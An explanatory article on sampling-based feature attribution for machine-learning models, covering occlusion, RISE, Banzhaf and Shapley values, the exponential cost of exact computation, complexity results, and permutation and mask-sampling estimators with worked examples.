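# Sampling feature subsets to explain model predictions: exponential cost, sample counts and accuracy

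## Explaining a prediction by hiding parts of the input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in that output. Perturbation-based explainers obtain these numbers by hiding some parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. They don't need access to the model's internals, so the same procedure works for image classifiers, language models and speech recognisers.

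A typical use is finding out why a model made a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined an image classifier that had found a cow in a photograph of several sheep. Their map of the important pixels showed that the classifier had mistaken the black sheep for a cow, possibly because its training data contained few black sheep.

### Features, masks and scores

A feature is a unit of the input that the explainer shows or hides as a whole, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word, a token (the word fragment that language models read) or a patch of a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's energy over time and frequency). A subset S, or coalition, is the set of features left visible in one masked input. The mask is a list with a one for each visible feature and a zero for each hidden feature. An input with d features has 2^d subsets, because each feature is either visible or hidden.

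Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so a hidden feature needs a replacement, called the baseline. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists the replacements in use, including zeros, a default such as grey, blurring, values drawn from other data, and content from a generative model. Some of these hide less than they appear to. Blurring, for example, leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable.

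The score function v(S) is the model output being explained, computed with only the features in S visible. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class. For generated text, which has no single class, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the likelihood of the model's original output given the masked input, averaged over tokens so that long outputs do not score lower because of their length. For speech recognition and translation, *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift from their original values. A large shift means that hiding the features changed the prediction substantially, so importance is assigned to the hidden features.

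An evaluation is one run of the model on one masked input, and the budget m is the number of evaluations used for one explanation. Evaluations are the natural measure of computation because they take up most of the computing time, as *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) confirmed for several estimators. The counts below assume a fixed baseline, so each evaluation yields one value of v(S).

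### Four rules for attributions

An attribution is the number a feature receives as its share of the output. Several rules can turn scores into attributions, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare the main ones in *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of their catalogue. In the formulas, D is the set of all features and i is the feature receiving the attribution.

The simplest rule hides one feature at a time and compares the result with the intact input:

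$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Hiding one feature at a time requires d + 1 model evaluations, one for the intact input and one for each of the d features. In image work, this method is called occlusion.

Petsiuk and colleagues instead define the importance of a pixel as the mean score over random masks in which that pixel is visible:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S]$$

If the explainer hides each of the d features independently with probability one half, all subsets of visible features are equally likely, and the expectation for feature i is the model's average output over the 2^(d−1) subsets that contain i. Computing this exactly for every feature takes 2^d − 1 model evaluations, because every subset except the empty one contains at least one feature. RISE estimates these averages from a random sample of masks.

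A natural refinement is to subtract the mean score when the feature is hidden. At probability one half this difference of means is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure power in voting bodies. Matching each subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i gives its usual form:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

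The exact calculation uses all 2^d subsets.

The Shapley value also comes from game theory and also needs all 2^d. Imagine revealing the features one by one in random order, starting from a fully hidden input. The Shapley value of i is the average change in score at the moment when i appears:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

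The Banzhaf and Shapley values average the same differences with different weights. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, while the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, 1/d for d features, and divides it equally among the subsets of that size. With three features, each feature has four differences to average. The Banzhaf value gives each a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to the difference with no other feature visible, 1/3 to the one with both other features visible, and 1/6 to each of the two with one other feature visible.

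Other explainers, LIME among them, fit a simple model called a surrogate to the scores and read the attributions off its coefficients.

### A worked example

For example, a model with three features, A, B and C, might give a score of 1 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. A model that detects negative film reviews might behave this way on a review containing the words "dreadful", "awful" and "Tuesday". Either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for a negative verdict, and "Tuesday" has no effect.

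| Visible features | Mask (A, B, C) | Score v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The four rules turn these eight scores into the following attributions.

| Rule | A | B | C | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
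| Mean score when visible | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 7 |
| Difference of means (Banzhaf) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

Hiding one feature at a time evaluates only the full input and the three pairs. All four score 1, so every feature gets 0 and the model appears not to depend on any of them. The only subsets that score 0 are the two in which A and B are both hidden, and this method never evaluates them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) made the same argument in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value leaves the answer at 1, which wrongly suggests that both are irrelevant. Explainers hide features in combination to avoid this problem. Such redundancy is not unusual, and Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can leave a whole group of correlated features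 with attributions near zero even when the group matters a great deal.

The mean score when visible is 1 for both A and B, because every subset containing either feature scores 1. The four subsets containing C score 0, 1, 1 and 1, so C gets 0.75, which is high for a feature the model ignores. This is also the average over all eight subsets. When each feature is visible with probability one half, this rule always gives a feature the overall average plus half its Banzhaf value, here 0.75 + 0.25 for A and 0.75 + 0 for C. The two rules therefore rank features identically when calculated exactly, but only the Banzhaf value gives an irrelevant feature a value of zero.

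The subsets with A average 1, and those without A score 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the difference of means for A is 0.5. By symmetry, B also gets 0.5. The subsets without C average 0.75, as do those with C, so C gets 0. The Shapley value uses the six orders in which the three features can be added. In each order, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the first of A and B is added. A causes this jump in three orders, B causes it in the other three, and C never does.

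The Banzhaf and Shapley values are equal here only because the example is so small. If any one of the three features were enough for a score of 1, each feature would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. With ten such features, the gap would widen. Each would have a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of 1/512, because a feature would change the score only when the other nine were all hidden, which is the case in one of their 512 subsets.

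Shapley values always add up to the score of the full input minus the score of the fully hidden one. A Banzhaf value is the average effect of revealing a feature when the others are visible or hidden at random. Banzhaf values need not add up to the same total, but if two features merge into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two old ones. In the case where any of three features is enough, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging two of them gives a feature with a value of 1/2 under both methods, which equals the sum of the old Banzhaf values but not the sum of the old Shapley values, 2/3. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, though they accept that the choice between the two properties may depend on the use. Liu and colleagues note that many regard the Banzhaf value as more intuitive for AI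 applications, since it counts every subset equally, and that it tends to be more robust.

The choice of baseline also changes the Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over both values a masked feature could have had, so a fully masked "OR" already has an expected result of 3/4. That leaves 1/4 to share, and each feature gets 1/8. With a baseline of 0, each would get 1/2. Neither pair of values is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share them.

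### Three yardsticks

An explainer that samples subsets can fail in two ways. Its attributions may differ from those computed using all subsets, which is sampling error. Even attributions computed using all subsets may be a poor guide to what the model relies on, which is a failure of faithfulness. Researchers measure these failures differently.

The most direct measurement of sampling error is the error against exact values. Liu and colleagues report it as a relative squared error, where $\hat{a}$ is the list of estimated attributions and $a$ the exact one:

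$$\frac{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If an explainer estimated 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 in the example above, the error against the exact values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would be 0.03/0.5, or 0.06. The drawback is that this measure requires the exact values, which are feasible to compute when d is small or when the model's structure permits a shortcut. Decision trees permit one, which allowed Liu and colleagues to test their estimator on data with as many as 241 features.

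When exact values are impractical to compute, researchers measure how well repeated runs agree. They explain the same input several times with the same settings, changing only the random subsets, and compare the resulting rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs, and the average is 1 when every run ranks the features identically. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, LIME scored 0.889 for its ten most important image regions, and two other explainers scored 0.852 and 0.723. Agreement can be much lower, as in a confident credit refusal described in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). Two runs of the same Shapley estimator produced substantially different lists of reasons for the refusal, although the model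 and the applicant were the same.

Both measurements cover only sampling error. Hiding one feature at a time has no sampling error because it involves no sampling, but in the A-or-B example it returns 0, 0, 0 on every run and so misses every feature the model depends on.

An explanation's faithfulness should be tested against the model's behaviour, and human judgement is a poor substitute. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation highlights the road, but an evaluator who expects to see only the car will mark it down. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed the deletion curve. The tester removes features from most to least important and plots the model's performance (in their case, the probability of the predicted class) against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, performance drops early and the area under the curve is small.

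In the A-or-B example, removing A, then B, then C gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, starting with the intact input. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.5 under the curve. Any order in which C is not last gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an area of about 0.83. Hiding one feature at a time leaves all three tied, and breaking the tie at random gives an average area of 0.72. The curve depends only on the order of removal, so ranking features by their mean score when visible gives the same area of 0.5 as the Shapley value, even though the mean score assigns 0.75 to C.

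Whether a larger or smaller area under the curve is better depends on the performance measure. Fucci and colleagues remove parts of a spectrogram in steps of 5%. For speech recognition they track word error rate, which rises as transcripts get worse, so a larger area is better. For translation they use BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation, so a smaller area is better. Many studies also report the insertion curve, which starts from a fully hidden input and restores the most important features first.

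Deletion curves measure the model's sensitivity along only one path of masks, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out. In the example, that path visits four of the eight subsets. The masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of what is missing. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, raise this problem for language models, where deleting tokens outright can leave text unlike any the model was trained on. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to retrain the model on masked data before measuring the drop. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained model is no longer the one the user wanted to explain.

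## Why exact attribution needs every subset

The Banzhaf and Shapley formulas use 2^d evaluations, one for each subset of features, and a method that can only run the model needs all of them to be exact. For some models, a method that also uses the model's parameters can compute the exact values faster, but for many common models there is probably no faster method that always works. These limits on exact computation don't determine how many samples a good approximation needs.

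### The cost of direct calculation

One pass over all the subsets gives every feature's attribution, because the formulas for different features use the same scores. A score depends on which features are visible, not on the order in which they appeared, so the calculation doesn't need to go through every order. Doing so would take longer, since sixteen features have 65,536 subsets but about 2 × 10^13 orders.

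| Input | Features d | Subsets 2^d | Time at 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a 4 × 4 grid of patches | 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds |
| Image in a 7 × 7 grid of cells | 49 | about 5.6 × 10^14 | about 18,000 years |
| Spectrogram patches, at a count used in speech work | 3,000 | about 10^903 | about 4 × 10^892 years |

Each extra feature doubles the computation, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more features in the same time. Memory can run out even sooner. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested the widely used shap library's exact method, which goes through all subsets. It ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor for every dataset they tested with more than 20 features.

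### Why a black-box explainer cannot skip a subset

A black-box explainer's only information about a model is the model's scores on masked inputs. Suppose the explainer stops without evaluating one subset T. Take two models whose scores agree on every subset except T, where the second model scores higher by D. The explainer receives the same scores from both models, so it makes the same evaluations and returns the same attributions. If the true attributions differ, the returned ones are wrong for at least one model, so the explainer is not exact for every model. Choosing subsets at random does not help, because the argument applies to any given set of random draws.

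The true attributions do differ. Let s be the number of features in T. For a feature inside T, the score v(T) appears once in the Shapley formula, in the difference between T and T without that feature. The weight of that difference is

$$\frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{s-1}^{-1} = \frac{1}{s\binom{d}{s}}$$

so the feature's Shapley value rises by D divided by s × C(d, s), where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. For a feature outside T, v(T) is the score before the feature appears and has a minus sign. That feature's value falls by D divided by (d − s) × C(d, s). Unless T is the empty or the full set, the rises and falls cancel, because the total of all Shapley values depends only on those two scores.

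In the film-review example, an explainer might skip the subset that contains "dreadful" and "awful" but not "Tuesday". The model scores 1 on that subset, but a second model could score 0 on it and match the first on every other subset. In the second model, the Shapley values of "dreadful" and "awful" would each be 1/6 lower and the value of "Tuesday" would be 1/3 higher. All three words would therefore have a value of 1/3, although "Tuesday" has no effect in the first model.

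With more features, a single subset usually matters much less. For d = 16 and s = 8, there are 12,870 subsets of that size, and an error of D on one of them shifts each feature's Shapley value by D/(8 × 12,870), or about 10^-5 D. If the score is a probability, D is at most 1, so the shift is at most about 0.00001. The explainer is no longer exact, but no user would notice. Errors on very small and very large subsets matter more. An error of D on the fully hidden or fully visible input moves all 16 Shapley values by D/16. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so an error of D on any subset moves every feature's value by D/32,768.

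The argument assumes that the unseen score could be anything, but prior knowledge about the model can make that assumption false. Suppose we know that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that revealing a feature never lowers them. Three evaluations would then determine every score in the film-review example. "Dreadful" alone scores 1, so every larger subset containing it also scores 1, and the same holds for "awful". "Tuesday" alone scores 0, so the empty subset also scores 0.

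Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, prove a similar result for data valuation, where the features are training examples and evaluating a subset means retraining the model on it. Any correct algorithm must train on every subset that affects at least one valuation. If only a known group of k examples can influence a prediction, only the 2^k subsets of that group matter. This reduction depends on knowing the group in advance. If only 10 of an image's 49 cells affected a classifier's output, 1,024 evaluations would be enough, but a black-box explainer could not be certain which 10.

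### Exact methods for linear models and trees

Linear models are the easiest case. If the model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, revealing feature i changes the score by the same amount whatever else is visible. With $b_i$ as the feature's baseline, its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both

$$a_i = w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

Even an exact attribution depends on the baseline. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write one linear model in two equivalent ways, with male coded as 0 in the first version and as 1 in the second. For the same man and a baseline of zero, gender's attribution is 0 in the first version and −10 in the second.

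A decision tree can be explained one leaf at a time. With a fixed baseline, a masked input reaches a given leaf only if certain features are visible and certain others are hidden. Suppose that p features must be visible, n must be hidden, and the leaf's output is c. In a random order of appearance, a feature that must be visible completes the requirement if it comes after the other p − 1 and before all n. A feature that must be hidden breaks the requirement if it comes after all p and before the other n − 1. The leaf therefore contributes

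$$c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,n!}{(p+n)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{p!\,(n-1)!}{(p+n)!}$$

to the Shapley values of these two kinds of feature. Adding the contributions of all leaves gives the exact values, and the work grows with the size of the tree instead of with 2^d.

A tree for the film-review model might check for "dreadful" first and for "awful" only if "dreadful" is hidden. The leaf for a visible "dreadful" adds 1 to that word's Shapley value. The leaf for a visible "awful" and a hidden "dreadful" adds 1/2 to the value for "awful" and −1/2 to the value for "dreadful". The third leaf outputs 0 and contributes nothing. The totals are 1/2 each, as before. If a model adds up the outputs of many trees, its Shapley values are the sums of the Shapley values for the individual trees. TreeSHAP, the best-known algorithm for trees, also uses the tree's structure to avoid going through every subset.

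Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, found a more general condition. Their theorem covers the version in which each hidden feature takes a random value, independently of the others. Computing Shapley values is then about as hard as computing the model's average output. The proof starts from the fact that the Shapley weights depend only on subset size. It is therefore enough to know $V_k$, the total score of all subsets containing k of the other d − 1 features, once with feature i visible and once with it hidden. If each of the other features is visible with probability q, the average score is

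$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} q^k (1-q)^{d-1-k}\, V_k$$

Computing this average for d different values of q gives d linear equations, which determine the d unknown totals. Two sets of d averages replace an exponentially long sum. The method is fast whenever the averages are easy to compute, as they are for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees.

### Models with no known fast exact method

For other models, the obstacle is computing the averages. Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems, such as whether any input satisfies a given logical formula. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many inputs satisfy the formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods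 for every problem in #P. A count also answers the yes-or-no question, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as those in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Shapley values can contain such a count. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, consider models that accept or reject an input made of zeros and ones. Hidden features take either value with equal probability. The Shapley values for an input x then add up to the model's output M(x) minus the fraction of all inputs that it accepts, which gives

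$$\text{number of accepted inputs} = 2^d \left( M(x) - \sum_i a_i \right)$$

In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, the two features have Shapley values of 1/8 each. These add up to 1/4, which is the difference between the prediction, 1, and the average output over all four possible inputs. The average is therefore 3/4, which means that OR accepts 4 × 3/4 = 3 of the inputs. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values for arbitrary logical formulas would therefore also count their solutions quickly.

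Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that applying this curve makes computing exact Shapley values #P-hard. The result extends to neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations, since a single neuron of this kind is a logistic regression. Explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability allows the easy formula for linear models to be used again, but the attributions then describe a different output.

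The difficulty of computing exact attributions also depends on how the explainer fills in hidden features. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) identified easy and hard cases for several kinds of model and replacement. The table combines some of their results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues. "Fast" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means none exists unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

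| Model | Fixed baseline | Values from the data, ignoring the visible features | Values from data that match the visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | fast | fast | hard |
| Decision tree, or sum of trees | fast | fast | hard |
| Trees that classify by majority vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | hard | hard | hard |

The values in the last column are hard to compute even for a model that copies one feature to its output. The difference between the last two columns also explains why the literature seems to disagree about TreeSHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that, unless standard beliefs are wrong, no correction could make TreeSHAP both fast and exact for the replacements in the last column. According to Marzouk and colleagues, it usually computes the values in the second-to-last column, which are easy to compute for trees.

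The counting formula doesn't help when the baseline is fixed, because the Shapley values then add up to the difference between just two scores. Computing exact Shapley values is still hard for tree ensembles that vote. The proof starts with a logical formula made of m conditions that must all hold. The ensemble has one tree per condition, which votes yes if its condition holds and an extra feature is visible, and m − 1 more trees that always vote no. A majority therefore requires all m of the first trees to vote yes. If the input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, each subset of the other features corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

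Only some ways of simplifying a network make exact Shapley values easier to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that they are hard to compute for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, even with one hidden layer. If the number of neurons per layer is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time at any depth, although the exponent of the polynomial grows with that number.

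Hardness results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The method of Boetius and colleagues starts with all subsets in one group and uses the network's weights to compute lower and upper bounds on the group's scores. If the bounds are equal, the group is finished. Otherwise the method splits the group into subsets with and without a chosen feature, then repeats the process on both. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 regions, it found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds. Evaluating all 2^64 subsets at 1,000 a second would take about 585 million years. The method was fast because the score was constant across large groups of subsets.

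The same method was less successful on some tabular datasets. Within ten minutes it produced exact values for up to 25 features. For one dataset with 60 features, it narrowed every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but did not reach the exact values. For three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it did not find tight bounds.

### Additive and relative error

Even when exact values take too long to compute, approximate ones may take little computation, depending on how one measures the error. An additive guarantee keeps the estimate within a fixed distance of the true value, such as 0.01, while a relative guarantee keeps it within a fixed percentage of the true value. If the true value is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.008, the additive error is 0.006, but the relative error is 300%.

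Bounding the relative error can be as hard as computing exact values. Arenas and colleagues consider rules that accept an input if at least one of several combinations of conditions holds, such as "dreadful", or "not" together with "good". They prove that no polynomial-time method, even a randomised one, can guarantee any fixed relative error below 100% for all such rules, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. When the true value is 0, any percentage of it is also 0, so the method would have to return exactly 0 and would therefore reveal whether a feature matters at all. To show that this is hard to determine, they take a rule and add a new feature that is sufficient on its own for acceptance. The new feature has a value of 0 only if the original rule already accepted every input, which is hard to check. They also show that deciding which of two features has the larger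 value is hard for such rules, so guaranteeing a correct ranking is hard too.

That proof fills in hidden features at random, but the problem is still hard with a fixed baseline. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. An artificial neuron with a hard threshold and a baseline of zero works the same way. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) restates the known result that deciding whether a player's Shapley value is 0 in such a game is NP-hard, which again rules out a fast algorithm with a guaranteed relative error.

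An additive guarantee avoids the problem because it doesn't require distinguishing 0 from a tiny positive number. In *Approximating power indices* (2009), Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues estimate a player's Banzhaf value in games that a coalition either wins or loses. They draw random coalitions containing the player and count how often removing that player turns a win into a loss. The number of samples they need depends on the additive error and confidence level they want, not on the number of coalitions. For the same reason, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

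### When exponentially many samples are necessary

If scores stay between 0 and 1, the same number of samples per feature gives the same guarantee on additive error for 16, 49 or 3,000 features, even though the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features.

In practice, the acceptable error shrinks as the number of features grows. If the attributions of 3,000 patches sum to 1, the average is 1/3,000, and an error of 0.01 would be 30 times that size. The number of samples in the standard guarantee grows with the inverse square of the error. Keeping the error proportional to the average attribution therefore takes about 3,750 times as many samples per feature for 3,000 features as for 49. The number of subsets grows far more, by a factor of about 10^888.

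The inference does hold for relative error when the true values are exponentially small. In the earlier model, any one visible feature is enough for a score of 1. With 49 features instead of ten, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^48. An explainer that draws subsets uniformly would need about 2.8 × 10^14 samples on average to find one in which a given feature changes the score. A thousand samples would almost certainly give an estimate of 0, with a negligible additive error and a relative error of 100%. Each feature's Shapley value in the same model is 1/49, and a modest number of random orders is enough to estimate it.

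Shapley values can be exponentially small too. If a model scores 1 on a single subset of 24 features out of 49 and 0 on all others, the earlier formula for one changed subset gives each of those 24 features a value of about 7 × 10^-16. Shapley values are also used in databases to measure how much each stored fact contributes to a query's answer. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) shows that for a basic class of queries every value is either 0 or not too small, so an efficient additive estimate can also give a relative guarantee. If queries can require that a fact be absent, some values become exponentially small. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that the same sampling method then needs exponentially many samples for a relative guarantee.

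Random sampling is essential to getting the additive guarantee with few evaluations. An explainer that always evaluates the same short list of subsets can be badly wrong about a model that behaves differently on all the others. Bachrach and colleagues prove that, for games in general, no deterministic method can match the accuracy of random sampling with a polynomial number of evaluations. Even with randomness, no method that uses a polynomial number of evaluations can make the error shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/d.

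## Averaging over random subsets and the size of the error

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the mean score when visible are all averages over subsets, so an explainer can estimate them without computing every term. It can use the Monte Carlo method, which draws subsets at random with the same probabilities as the weights in the formula, runs the model on each and averages the results. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many repetitions, and they approach the exact value as the number of draws grows.

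Game theorists used random sampling to estimate Shapley values long before anyone used these values to explain neural networks. An early Monte Carlo study treated the US Electoral College as a voting game with 51 players and found a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. *Values of Large Games, VI* (Mann and Shapley, 1962) later showed how to calculate the values exactly, and the results agreed with the earlier study.

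### Sampling random orders

Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, turned the random-order definition of the Shapley value into a general estimation method, now usually called permutation sampling. It has four steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the fully hidden input and reveal the features one at a time in that order, running the model after each step.
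3. Credit each feature with the change in score at the moment it appears.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's credits.

One order gives one draw for every feature and takes about d evaluations. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) count nd + 1 evaluations for n orders, because the fully hidden input needs to be evaluated only once. The fully visible input is also the same in every order, so storing its score reduces the number to n(d − 1) + 2.

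Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the same idea but estimate each feature separately. For each draw, they pick a new random order and new random replacement values for the hidden features, then run the model just before and just after the feature appears. Chen and colleagues point out that walking through the whole order instead halves the number of evaluations, since each score serves as the "after" of one feature and the "before" of the next. They also note that the attributions then add up to exactly the right total, because the intermediate scores cancel within every order. Estimating features separately, however, lets the explainer spend more draws on the features whose credits vary most.

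Here are four random orders for the film-review model, which scores 1 if A ("dreadful") or B ("awful") is visible and ignores C ("Tuesday").

| Order | Scores, starting fully hidden | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

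The exact values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. By chance, A came before B in three of the four orders, so its estimate was too high. C's estimate is exact after any number of orders, because revealing C never changes the score.

These four orders happen to pass through all eight subsets, so the explainer could have calculated the exact values with the same number of evaluations. Sampling is worthwhile only when the subsets far outnumber the evaluations. With few features, repeated subsets also affect comparisons between methods. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, recommend storing every score so that a repeated subset needs no new evaluation. In their test with ten features, drawing single changes gave a smaller error than walking through whole orders, for the same number of distinct subsets. But ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so repeats were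 common. With 50 features, most repeats disappear, and walking through whole orders should regain its advantage.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE estimates a different attribution, the mean score when a feature is visible. Let M_i(S) be 1 if subset S contains feature i and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that a mask leaves the feature visible. Petsiuk and colleagues begin by writing the mean as a sum over all subsets:

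$$\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S] = \sum_S v(S)\,P(S \mid i \in S) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_S v(S)\,M_i(S)\,P(S)$$

The second step uses the definition of conditional probability. The chance of drawing S and finding i in it is P(S) if S contains i and zero otherwise, which is M_i(S)P(S). The last sum is the expected value of the score times M_i, so an explainer can estimate it with m random masks:

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{1}{pm}\sum_{k=1}^{m} v(S_k)\,M_i(S_k)$$

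RISE adds up the masks, each weighted by its score, and divides the sum by pm, the expected number of masks in which each feature is visible. Each evaluation contributes to the estimate for every visible feature, so RISE can use the same m evaluations for the whole image.

When each feature is kept with probability p = 1/2, the mean score of the masks that keep a feature minus the mean score of the masks that hide it estimates that feature's Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia, in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), call this maximum sample reuse, because every score is used in the estimate for every feature. The simpler alternative is to draw a subset and evaluate it with and without one feature, but that pair of scores is used only in that feature's estimate. According to their analysis, reuse reduces the number of samples needed for a given guarantee by a factor equal to the number of features.

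Suppose an explainer draws four masks for the film-review model, with p = 1/2. The first mask leaves A and C visible (score 1), the second only C (score 0), the third A and B (score 1), and the fourth only A (score 1).

| Estimate from four masks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores when visible, divided by the expected count of 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same sum, divided by the actual count | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
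| *Exact mean when visible* | *1* | *1* | *0.75* |
| Difference of means, using actual counts | 1 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| *Exact Banzhaf value* | *0.5* | *0.5* | *0* |

C receives −0.5 although the model ignores it. Both masks that hid C happened to show A, while one of the two that showed C hid both A and B. Permutation sampling avoids this error by comparing two inputs that differ in only one feature. Mask averaging compares two groups of inputs that also differ in their other features, and it relies on many masks to even out those differences. Liu and colleagues warn that this can give maximum sample reuse high variance, because the scores are generally much larger than the changes that single features cause.

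### Sharing evaluations between Shapley estimates

Reusing masks is easy for the Banzhaf value because every subset has the same weight. Shapley weights depend on subset size, and no single distribution of masks gives the right weights both for the subsets that contain a feature and for those that lack it. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, solve the problem with an algorithm called SVARM. It splits each Shapley value into two weighted means, one of the scores with feature i visible and one of the scores with it hidden:

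$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_S\, v(S \cup \{i\}) \;-\; \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_S\, v(S), \qquad w_S = \frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}$$

SVARM then alternates between two kinds of draw. The first picks a number s of visible features with probability 1/(sH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, and shows a random set of that size. The score updates the "visible" mean of every feature in the set. The second picks the number of hidden features in the same way, and the score updates the "hidden" mean of every feature left out. Only these probabilities give each feature the correct Shapley weights. With three features, the first kind of draw shows one, two or three of them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. If it shows A and C, the score updates the "visible" means of both.

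Each feature takes part in a fraction 1/H of the draws of each kind, which is 22% for 50 features. A refinement, Stratified SVARM, updates every feature with every evaluation by keeping a separate mean for each subset size. When the algorithm evaluates a set of size s, each feature in the set gets a sample of "visible together with s − 1 others", and each feature outside it gets a sample of "hidden while s others are visible". At the end, the algorithm subtracts the hidden mean from the visible mean for each number of other visible features, and averages these differences with equal weight, as the Shapley formula requires.

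Each feature now has 2d means, and the algorithm needs at least one sample of each mean before it can give an estimate. The start-up procedure that Kolpaczki and colleagues describe takes about 500 evaluations for 50 features.

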